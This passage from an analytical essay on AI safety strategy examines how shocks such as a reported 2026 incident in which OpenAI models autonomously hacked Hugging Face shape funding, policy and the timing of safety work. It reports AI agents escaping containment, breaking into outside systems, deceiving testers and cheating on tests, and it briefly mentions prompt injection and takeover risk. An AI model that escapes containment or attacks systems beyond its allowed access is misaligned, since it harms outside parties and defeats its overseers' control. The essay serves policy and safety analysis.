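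On Christiano's timeline, a warning in 2028 would still leave time for fast responses. OpenAI paused a training run in four weeks, and Anthropic had begun moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work by the end of November, a little over four months after the July disclosure. A 2028 warning would therefore be useful mainly to companies, and to governments that had already hired their experts and drafted their laws.

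Longer forecasts make the condition much easier to meet. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for the full automation of work. If the danger became irreversible at the start of 2040, a warning as late as October 2037 would leave the same research team time to finish. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. On the sceptics' view, almost any warning would come early enough, even if society had ignored several before it.

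However, a median can hide substantial near-term risk. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Such AI might not be dangerous immediately, and people might keep control of it. But a government that started the 27-month response in December 2026 would not get its first results until March 2029.

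## Can a shock lead to the wrong response?

Even a timely warning can lead to the wrong response. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans feared that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads, and the US government set out to build better rockets. Congress passed a large education act within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. For people who think companies are already developing AI too fast, a shock that started a similar race would be worse than no shock. Others worry that governments will fix the wrong problem, that people will get used to near misses, or that a warning will discredit whoever gave it.

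### More money for building AI

ChatGPT showed investors, as well as the public, what a language model could do, but total investment in AI did not jump immediately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that global corporate investment, which includes acquisitions and share sales, fell from $253 billion in 2022 to $201 billion in 2023, when interest rates were high. It recovered to $253 billion in 2024 and reached $582 billion in 2025.

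Money did move quickly into the technology behind ChatGPT. An earlier edition of the index found that private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to about $25 billion. By 2025 it was $171 billion, about half of all private investment in AI. ChatGPT is the obvious cause of the 2023 jump, but some boom would probably have come anyway, because Google and Anthropic had already built similar chatbots but not released them.

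A fair comparison with safety funding requires figures that cover the same years and use the same definition throughout. Private investment is a better measure than total corporate investment, because the total includes acquisitions, which mostly transfer existing companies to new owners. For safety, Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder, has figures for its commitments in both 2024 and 2025 that use the same definition.

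| Year | Private investment in AI companies | Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $151 billion | $168 million | About 900 to 1 |
| 2025 | $345 billion | $351 million | About 980 to 1 |

Both more than doubled, so the gap in dollars did too, but the ratio hardly changed. Including other funders lowers the ratio somewhat. The grants listed in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of grantmakers, total roughly $550 million for 2025, with some double counting, which makes the ratio about 620 to 1. A stricter definition of safety raises it again, since *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, implies only about $217 million for the same year. All these ratios overstate the imbalance, because they omit what companies and governments spend on safety, and because many of the companies that investors fund only build applications on other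 people's models.

Safety may have gained ground in 2026. The bulletin's forecasts for the year total about $1.8 billion, and private investment in AI would have to exceed $1.1 trillion to keep the ratio at its 2025 level. The ratio is also a poor guide to how much safety research the world needs, which depends on how hard the problems are.

Shocks may not put investors off AI, even when they are accidents rather than successful products like ChatGPT. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company's head, Clément Delangue, said it was "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers several possible disasters and finds that most could be used to argue for more AI. Doctors would want AI to develop treatments after a pandemic created with AI's help, and companies would want AI to defend their networks after an AI cyberattack. A military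 success would be even less likely to cause a backlash. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, and an army that sees such results will want robots of its own.

The main evidence against this worry is what OpenAI did in 2026. Mowshowitz quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it was "a good time to slow down" and that the company had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. An accident that exposes a company's own failures may therefore have a different effect from a product launch. But this evidence covers only one company over a few months, and OpenAI kept releasing new models.

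### Fixing the visible harm

Governments find it easier to respond to a harm when its victims are familiar and an agency is already responsible for it. In November 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported that they had obtained detailed plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). The plans included mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid, and a senator planned a hearing for January (Carey, 2026, *GAO*).

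A chatbot that helps a terrorist is a serious problem, but it is doing what its user asked. Better filters could stop it without affecting a model that pursues aims nobody gave it. If all the funding and laws that follow a shock focus on filters and network security, the danger of misaligned aims will remain.

OpenAI published its original notice of the July incident under the heading "Security". In a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company wrote that it had initially understood the incident primarily as a security issue but now attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Some outside advice also focused on defence. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommended a common standard for security alerts, identifiers for AI agents that deal with critical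 infrastructure, and an exchange for companies to jointly detect hostile agents. These measures would help victims notice an attack sooner but wouldn't make a model less likely to attack.

A narrow response can even hamper defence. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them, to make hacking harder. When Hugging Face was hacked, it found that it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself, and had to use Chinese ones.

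But many people did draw the broader lesson. Within a week of the disclosure, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an analysis with the heading "Misalignment Is Now in the Real World". CNAS (2026) argued that making advanced models reliably pursue human objectives was still an unsolved scientific problem, and that the next incident might end far worse. The White House's task force also included "model control" in its study of AI risk.

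Some critics make the opposite complaint, that talk of misaligned aims distracts from negligence. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warned that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it. By then a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blamed careless testing and called on Congress to regulate, with mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders.

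The two sides disagree more about causes than about remedies. Someone who fears misaligned models would want all four of Klonick's measures, since good containment limits the damage whether or not the model is misaligned. But those measures would not be enough if models became able to defeat any containment, so someone would still have to study why models misbehave.

Whether a response is wrong also depends on which harms a person cares about. In a speech at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, US Vice-President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks rather than only existential ones (Lawless, 2023, *Countries at UK summit vow to tackle AI’s ‘catastrophic’ risks*). Governments that act on fraud or terrorism make a mistake only if they then assume that they have dealt with loss of control as well.

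### Getting used to near misses

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger disaster and coined the term *normalisation of deviance* for how an organisation comes to accept something it once considered unsafe. On several earlier space shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle returned safely, NASA's managers and engineers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On 28 January 1986, Challenger's seals failed in cold weather and all seven astronauts died. NASA made a similar mistake with insulating foam that broke off during launches, until a piece fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

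*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies work under the same conditions as NASA did: commercial pressure, false assurance from past success, information that does not reach the people who need it, and weak independent oversight. NASA could investigate its accidents and fly again, but a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to learn from it. This argument from analogy shows why AI companies might get used to danger, but it does not measure whether they have.

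There are some signs that, before July 2026, AI developers were already acting much as Vaughan described. An OpenAI employee said that the company had usually just patched each escape. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that developers had long expected an incident like the July one and still did not know how to prevent it, which she called an "open secret" (Toner 2026). Carrying on despite expecting an accident they could not prevent is close to the behaviour in Vaughan's account.

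Something similar may have happened among people who build products with AI. In December 2025, Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* discussed an essay by security researcher Johann Rehberger on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hostile puts instructions in text that an AI reads. Willison had long worried that nobody would care about such attacks until they caused serious economic harm.

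*The factory gate fallacy* applies a model from industrial safety in which, for every fatal accident, there are many minor ones and even more near misses. It finds hundreds of minor AI accidents and thousands of near misses on record. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent also got into the data portal of Australia's public health system, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). A safety engineer would treat these incidents as information about what might go wrong, but someone under pressure to release a product may treat them as proof that the system can cope.

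A near miss can justify some confidence if a safeguard worked as designed, but very little if the harm was small by luck, as it probably was when the July models targeted a technology company instead of a hospital. An article in Just Security took the hopeful view that the 2026 hacking incidents were warning shots that people could "learn from at little cost".

OpenAI's responses have become stricter so far, as its September pause shows. The next few breaches will be a better test of whether the company is getting used to them. Shorter pauses and less detailed public reports after equally serious breaches would show that it is.

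### False alarms and party politics

In 1976 US officials feared a swine flu pandemic after an outbreak at an army base, and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness, and the head of the government's disease agency lost his job. A false alarm can make people slower to believe the next warning, even if that warning is correct.

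For AI, the usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version because it feared misuse, then released it in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to advertise them. They raised the same suspicion in July 2026. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes how people were divided over whether OpenAI's disclosure was a confession or a publicity stunt. The blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several reasons people gave for playing the event down, such as that AIs had been cheating on tests for years, and argues that these reasons miss the point.

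A successful precaution can make the original warning look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the danger was real. If a pause or a new safeguard prevented an AI disaster, people could likewise doubt that it had been needed, because they would never see the disaster.

There is little sign yet that warnings about AI have done much damage to the public credibility of the people who gave them. More than three years after the extinction statement, most Americans still tell pollsters that the possibility of extinction from AI concerns them. But the statement gave no date, so events could not easily refute it. Paul Christiano's warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years could do more damage to credibility because it has a time limit. A high risk is not a certainty, but if 2029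 ends without a takeover, many people will remember the warning as a failed prediction.

Partisanship would also do damage, because once party leaders take sides, their supporters tend to judge new evidence by which side it helps, as many Americans did with vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another accident would then convince only the people who were already worried. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown could start such a divide.

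But much of the response to the July incident crossed party lines. One day after the disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. A bipartisan group had also proposed the Great American AI Act, which would make developers of leading models disclose risks, according to Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. The attorneys general who opened investigations came from Alabama and Montana as well as California. Even a conservative editorial, Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI*, granted that "AI doomers" had a point about oversight. Independent safety standards had 86% support in a national poll, so it is unlikely that most of either party's voters opposed them.

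### What can people prepare in advance?

A proposal that is ready when a shock comes has the best chance of passing, whether or not it suits the problem. The Kill Switch Act appeared so quickly that somebody must have done most of the drafting beforehand. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down or restrict their systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Klonick objects that a kill switch doesn't address the failures behind the July incident, and that a bad rule is hard to replace once companies have organised themselves around it. Cookie consent notices on websites have survived for years although few people think they work well. Legislators could reduce this risk by checking a draft against several imagined incidents before a real one happens.

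In LawAI's account of an expert discussion of the 2026 incidents, Mackenzie Arnold, who directs the think tank's US law and policy work, called for three things before the next major incident: mandatory reporting backed by power to investigate, more insight into how companies use models internally, and a government able to respond.

Governments would also need to agree on what should trigger action. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common criteria for deciding when an incident is too serious for one country to handle alone, while leaving each government free to choose its own response. Such criteria are easier to agree on before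 anyone knows which company or country will be at fault. A threshold also guards against false alarms, because advocates can't treat every minor incident as a crisis, and against normalisation, because a company can't quietly change the threshold after crossing it.

In experiments on climate change, people perceived a bigger change when they saw whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they saw its temperatures on a graph. AI safety institutes might similarly get more attention by announcing that a model has crossed a stated threshold than by regularly publishing scores. Some advocates want the institutes to combine their results in one prominent report every six months.

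OpenAI chose its own outside investigators in July, including the security company CrowdStrike and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a government agency investigate incidents instead. A company would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The agency could then examine documents, test the model extensively, look at some of its inner workings, and order all relevant companies to improve their security.

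Air accident investigators are the usual model for such an agency, but AI investigators would find it harder to work out why a failure happened. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts AI with the Apollo programme, whose engineers worked out what had caused a fatal fire in 1967 and changed their methods. The incident regime proposal acknowledges that current tools cannot reliably explain why a model produced a given output. Investigators could still establish what the model did and which safeguards failed, and that is enough for many repairs.

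All of this takes trained people, and there are plenty of candidates. The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowships. Employing them before an emergency is harder, because a legislature may see little for them to do. Standing contacts between governments, such as the planned hotline between Washington and Beijing, have the same problem, because officials have to maintain and test them for years and may never use them.

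Some advocates want a timetable for the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month after a shock, setting out who will explain the event, who will brief officials and which policy they will ask for. They argue that the first plausible explanation tends to stick. But OpenAI itself first diagnosed the July incident as a security problem and only later as misalignment, so an advocate who commits to an explanation on the first day may be wrong and raise a false alarm. It would be safer to prepare the questions and contacts and leave the conclusion open.

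### Objections to relying on warning shots

Some campaigners object to hoping for a warning shot, since it means hoping that people will be hurt. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to preparation. A hospital can prepare for a train crash without hoping for one. But a group whose plans depend on a disaster has a motive to exaggerate one, and will have nothing to offer if none comes. Incident reports and trained investigators would be useful whether or not a disaster happens.

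Another objection is that by the time an AI system misbehaves, society may depend on it too heavily to shut it down. If hospitals, banks and armies all used the same model, shutting it down could do more immediate harm than the incident did. Its owners and users would then prefer a quick patch, even if they had agreed beforehand to a shutdown. A threshold for shutting down a system is therefore credible only if the system's users have something to fall back on.

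The most difficult objection is that AI companies hold the evidence and may be harmed by revealing it. A company that discloses that its model deceived its testers risks bad publicity, new restrictions and a lower share price. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* points out that tracing a pandemic to an AI model might require the developer's records of users' conversations. The developer might not have kept those records, might not recognise the relevant ones if the attacker had used several accounts and models, or might prefer to hide them. *The Hugging Face Incident* and similar commentary could be written only because OpenAI and its victim had published what they knew.

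OpenAI disclosed the July incident only after the victim had made the attack public. A company without that pressure may still hope that openness will earn it a reputation for safety. This works best if its rivals are equally open, because otherwise a company that discloses its incidents looks more dangerous than those that don't.

A legal safe harbour, which reduces the penalty for anyone who reports a problem promptly, would make honesty less risky. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, a recorded discussion, covers both safe harbours and the danger that people will abuse incident reporting. An AI company might recklessly cause a problem, then report it to escape liability. The law could limit this by protecting reports of near misses but not reports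 of damage to outsiders. OpenAI could then have reported its earlier internal escapes safely, but would still have been liable for the attack on Hugging Face.

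## Does reliance on shocks strengthen the case for acting as if AI will come soon?

According to the leverage argument, someone who expects AI in fifteen years may still do more good by working as if it will come in three, because far fewer people will have shared the work by then. Shocks matter to this argument because they affect when other people join the field. The argument is stronger if shocks bring in newcomers at times unrelated to how close AI is, since the field would still be small if AI came early. It is much weaker if newcomers always arrive shortly before AI does, since the field would then be large whether AI came early or late.

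### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument for acting as if AI will come soon was a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which argued that most research on specific dangers should wait. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord called this problem nearsightedness, and thought it could make early research worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He thought recruiting people or working out which problems matter could be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits accumulate. Experts at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040, which seemed to leave time to recruit first and do the research later.

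A reader answered the next day that AI might come in 10 years or in 50. If most safety research will happen after year 20, one researcher's share of the total is much larger if AI comes in 10 years than if it comes in 50.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a model with two premises. The first is that extra work has diminishing returns. When nobody knows whether a problem will take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, so the value of one extra researcher-year is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the total number of researcher-years. Open Philanthropy makes the same assumption about funding. The second premise is that more people will work on the problem later, so the total will be larger if AI comes late.

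To compare work aimed at the two cases, Cotton-Barratt multiplied three ratios:

value (soon) ÷ value (later) = [probability (soon) ÷ probability (later)] × [relevance (soon) ÷ relevance (later)] × [total effort (later) ÷ total effort (soon)]

Relevance means how useful today's work will still be when AI arrives. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on the soon case came out about three times as valuable, even though that case was judged less than a quarter as likely. But "soon" then meant within twenty years, and the product ranges from about 0.1 with the lowest estimate of each ratio to about 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt accepted that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

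### A worked example

Suppose the world starts with one unit of safety effort a year, and the value of an extra unit is 1 divided by the total effort made before AI arrives. The table compares AI arriving in 3 years with AI arriving in 15. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

| How effort changes | Total by year 3 | Total by year 15 | How much more an extra unit counts if AI comes in 3 years | Chance of early arrival that makes both cases equally important |
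|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth and no jump | 3 | 15 | 5 times | 17% |
| Steady growth of 25% a year | 4.3 | 123 | 29 times | 3% |
| Tenfold jump two years before AI arrives | 21 | 33 | 1.6 times | 39% |
| Tenfold jump after five years, whenever AI arrives | 3 | 105 | 35 times | 3% |

With smooth growth of 25% a year, the total effort after T years is (1.25^T − 1) ÷ ln 1.25. With a jump, the total is the sum of each year's effort. If effort jumps two years before AI arrives, the early case has one year at 1 unit a year and two at 10, and the late case has thirteen years at 1 and two at 10. If effort jumps after five years, AI arrives before the jump in the early case.

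The last column assumes that these are the only two possible dates. Under steady growth, someone who gives early arrival a 5% chance should still put that case first. If a jump always comes two years before arrival, they should put the late case first unless they think the chance of early arrival is nearly 40%. People who agree about when AI will come could therefore disagree about what to work on only because they expect shocks at different times.

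A real field can have both growth and shocks. With background growth of 25% a year, the ratio is about 16 if effort also jumps two years before arrival, and about 270 if it jumps after five years. A late jump therefore nearly removes the advantage of planning for early arrival only if the field would not otherwise grow, and AI safety has been growing. The growth rate also matters a good deal. Measured rates for safety staff fall on both sides of 25%, but at 10% a year the ratio without any jump is only about 10.

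Nobody can be sure that a shock will come, and this uncertainty helps the leverage argument more than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt points out that the right quantity is the average of 1 divided by total effort, rather than 1 divided by the average total effort. This gives extra weight to the possibility that effort never jumps, because an extra researcher matters most in that case. If effort is equally likely to jump tenfold two years before AI arrives or never to jump, the ratio is 3.9, compared with 5 if there is certain to be no jump and 1.6 if a jump is certain. Even with a 90% chance of a jump, the ratio is 2.2.

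### Do shocks follow the calendar or AI's progress?

Some past causes of attention, such as the Bletchley Park summit and the midterm elections, had fixed dates. Much of the coming funding for AI safety is also tied to a date. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model from July 2026, projects that the annual funding available for AI safety will rise almost 17-fold, from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, and then stay flat until 2035. The rise results from the model's assumption that Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation will be able to turn shares into cash in 2028. The dates on which people can sell their shares mostly don't depend on AI's progress, although the value of the shares does.

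The biggest shocks depended more on AI's abilities. ChatGPT had to be good enough to impress people, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had to be good enough to break in. But this doesn't mean that such shocks come a fixed time before AI that can transform or endanger the world. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and experts still disagree by a decade or more about when that AI will arrive.

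If AI comes late because progress is slow, each stage on the way probably lasts longer, including the stage after the shock. If a tenfold jump comes a third of the way to arrival, after one year in the early case and five in the late one, the totals are 21 and 105. The ratio is 5, the same as with no shock. With 25% growth as well, the ratio is 35, compared with 29 without the shock. So a shock that comes at a given stage of AI's progress need not weaken the leverage argument.

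Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if each improvement in AI is difficult or expensive, advanced AI will arrive later and the final stretch of progress towards it will also be slower. Governments and donors would then have longer to mobilise, even after rapid progress had begun.

The leverage argument would weaken most if attention reliably jumped two years before the arrival of the AI in question, but nobody can check for that pattern because such AI has not arrived. The record fits shocks that loosely track AI's abilities, with money arriving on a separate timetable that depends on share sales. If that reading is right, reliance on shocks leaves the case for acting early about as strong as it would be if attention grew steadily, and the timing of share sales makes it somewhat stronger.

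### Newcomers need people to teach them

The ratio of 1.6 also assumes that newcomers are useful as soon as they join. If they need a year of training, the totals fall from 21 and 33 to 12 and 24, and the ratio rises to 2. If they need two years, a shock two years before AI arrives adds nothing in time, and the ratio returns to 5. A government research team that takes 27 months to produce results would also be too late.

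Training new researchers is slow because too few people can supervise them. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that many organisations could not take on more junior researchers even when they had the money. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many people before the quality of the work falls, so organisations hire those who need hardly any supervision. AI tools may be making this worse, because juniors often accept bad model-written code that an experienced engineer would recognise, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

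Experience in other fields doesn't remove the problem either. In *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people with an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and similar work described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. People who found the move easy may have had less reason to take part in the interviews, but a shock would bring in many people like these 13.

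The field also needs enough people before it can spend more money well. *AI safety philanthropic capital* puts the funding available in 2028 at 31 times the 2025 level, but estimates that the field could use only 4.2 times the 2025 level well, or $0.92 billion. About $20 billion would accumulate unspent by the end of 2032, and the field could not absorb the full annual amount until 2033. This is a scenario, and it already appears to underestimate the field's capacity. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, although it defines safety more broadly.

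Coefficient Giving nevertheless blames a shortage of staff for money going unspent. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its recruiting post from May 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that this money would usually go unspent for another year if nobody took the job. One reader replied with a list of five organisations that could use another $10 million, and said another fund moves millions of dollars by hiring temporary grantmakers for a month or two. The post's author answered that much of the work now consists of spotting gaps and finding founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications. Both could be right, because established groups may be able to spend more immediately even if new groups still need founders.

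### Preparing for a crowd

People who join now can train, manage and fund those who join after a shock, which gives early work a value that the simple model leaves out. Cotton-Barratt's other model takes this to an extreme by assuming that all growth comes from work already done. Doing 1% more work today then makes the field 1% larger at every later date. If each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success, that extra 1% helps equally whether AI comes in 3 years or in 15. The advantage of the early case disappears, and with the median estimates from Oxford the later case becomes about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

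The same reasoning applies to a shock. If each experienced researcher can train five newcomers, having 1% more experienced researchers before the shock means 1% more useful newcomers after it. A researcher who trains nobody adds only their own work, which is a much smaller share of the total once the field has grown tenfold. Reliance on shocks therefore supports preparing early more clearly than it supports betting that AI will come soon.

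80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* makes the practical case for such preparation. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses with a team of seven, has taught more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work on AI safety full time. If the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to join the field, the effect would equal almost 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the figure of nearly 1,000 should be treated with caution because the best count of the whole field in 2025 was only about 1,100 FTEs. Either BlueDot defines a safety job more broadly or the count missed many people. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the conclusion because it gives career advice. Still, in a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people, over 60% named a specific recruiting or training project as one of the most important influences on their choice of work.

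Someone also has to do research before the shock, because people will learn more from a near miss with an AI system if they already have theories to test against it. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares today's AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad from a poison that nobody has identified. Another poisoning would frighten the alchemists but wouldn't tell them which substance was poisonous.

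*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a formal model of a funder who can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, or invest the money. In one version, shortly before AGI arrives, a fire alarm makes everyone aware that it is close, and the funder then spends a final portion of the savings. An alarm that allowed six months of extra spending improved the result by 36%, and one that allowed a year improved it by 56%. The best plan was still to spend faster before the alarm, rather than hold back more money for it.

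The result depends on many guesses about returns and growth, and the alarm releases the funder's own savings rather than money from other donors. Still, it shows that expecting an alarm isn't necessarily a reason to wait. In most of Cook and Corlouer's cases, the funder should have been spending 5% to 35% of its capital a year, but it was actually spending at most 3%.

### Work that expires and work that takes years

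Early research can go out of date before anyone needs it. That usually strengthens the case for planning on early arrival, because research on today's models is more likely to apply to AI that comes in 3 years than to AI that comes in 15. If it is 1.5 times as relevant, the median in Cotton-Barratt's small survey, the ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.4. If research kept only a tenth of its value in the late case, applying Ord's guess, and all of its value in the early case, the ratio would rise to 16. Work that builds general skills, reputations or institutions loses much less value.

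A ten-year research project isn't necessarily wasted if AI comes in five years. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand a half-completed research programme to AI systems once they can do research. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The handover only works if people can trust the AI to do the research.

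Other projects are useful only if AI comes late. Ord returned to the subject in 2026 with Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which argues that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. Ord's median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, and he puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about 1 in 5. A book takes about five years to have much influence, so its expected value is about 80% of what it would be if it were certain to have that influence in time.

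That calculation, however, treats both cases as equally important. Weighted by the ratios in the table, the book keeps roughly 70% of its value if an extra unit of work counts 1.6 times as much in the early case, 44% if it counts 5 times as much, and 12% if it counts 29 times as much. Ord notes that AI safety is more neglected now, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing late. Even so, he guesses that a project lasting 5 to 10 years would still be a person's best option about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

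The premise that more people will work on safety later could also be wrong. One reply in the forum discussion *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* suggests that safety may be neglected not only if AI comes soon but also if it comes very late, because a long slump in AI could scatter safety researchers and make their warnings look foolish. In that case, a shock would have increased the number of people working on safety only temporarily, and those who stayed would again be scarce and valuable.

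### Choosing work after the 2026 surge

For someone deciding in December 2026, part of the jump has already happened. Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly tripled in a year. If total effort also tripled and then stayed level, the totals in the simplest version of the model would rise from 3 and 15 to 9 and 45. The ratio would still be 5, so the surge alone would be no reason to switch between planning for early AI and planning for late AI. An additional researcher would be worth a third as much in both cases. Effort has probably grown less than money, so the reduction should be smaller.

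Growth that is still to come does change the ratio. Most of the donations expected from Anthropic's employees have yet to arrive, and the organisations that receive them will then have to hire and train people. Much of that money would have had little time to do any good if AI arrived in late 2029, whereas all of it could have done some good if AI arrived in 2041. This favours planning for early arrival, at least for people who can already do useful work.

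An essay on the blog Multiplier considers someone who can either start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree. The degree would make each year of work 40% more productive until the end of 2036. The essay estimates that 15% of the important decisions about AI will fall before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. The degree is then the better choice, scoring 63 (45 × 1.4) against 60 (15 + 45) for starting work immediately.

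The essay next counts work before 2029 three times as much as later work, because the problem is more neglected then and the targets are clearer. With that weighting, going straight to work now comes out ahead, 90 to 63. The factor of three is shaky, as it comes from a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving staff that asked a slightly different question. But any factor above 1.2 would reverse the choice.

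The two theories of growth give different factors when we compare AI arriving at the end of 2028, two years after the course would begin, with AI arriving at the start of 2033, the middle of the later period. Steady growth of 25% a year gives totals of 2.5 and 12.6, a factor of 5, so the student should skip the degree. A tenfold jump two years before arrival gives totals of 20 and 24, a factor of exactly 1.2, so the two choices are equally good.

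Forethought's advice also depends on the kind of work. It suggests that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should concentrate on AI arriving within a few years. Funders should plan for about 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. People trying to improve the future after a safe transition, for instance by preventing a small group from seizing power with AI, should plan for even later.

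One of Forethought's reasons is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world that survives is in better shape. In its two sets of estimates, that future is 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. That difference hardly matters if early work counts 29 times as much, but it would cancel most of the advantage if early work counts only 1.6 times as much. The estimates are rough, and Forethought admits it could have ranked the two dates the other way on another day.

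Donors face a different choice about when to give. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the donor Jeff Kaufman, like Coefficient Giving, favours giving while money is still scarce. Giving early makes sense even for someone who expects AI in 2040, provided the charity can use the money now.

The same scarcity should guide people choosing jobs. A good researcher who joins in 2027 will have more colleagues and funding than one who joined in 2022, and each extra paper they write will probably make less difference. People who can supervise five newcomers, run an organisation or decide which projects deserve $30 million have become more valuable, because money and applicants have arrived faster than people who can put them to use. A student who can't yet do any of these things has a good reason to learn, and should prefer a job that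 teaches these skills by 2028 to a course that delays learning them until 2029, unless the course makes a very large difference.
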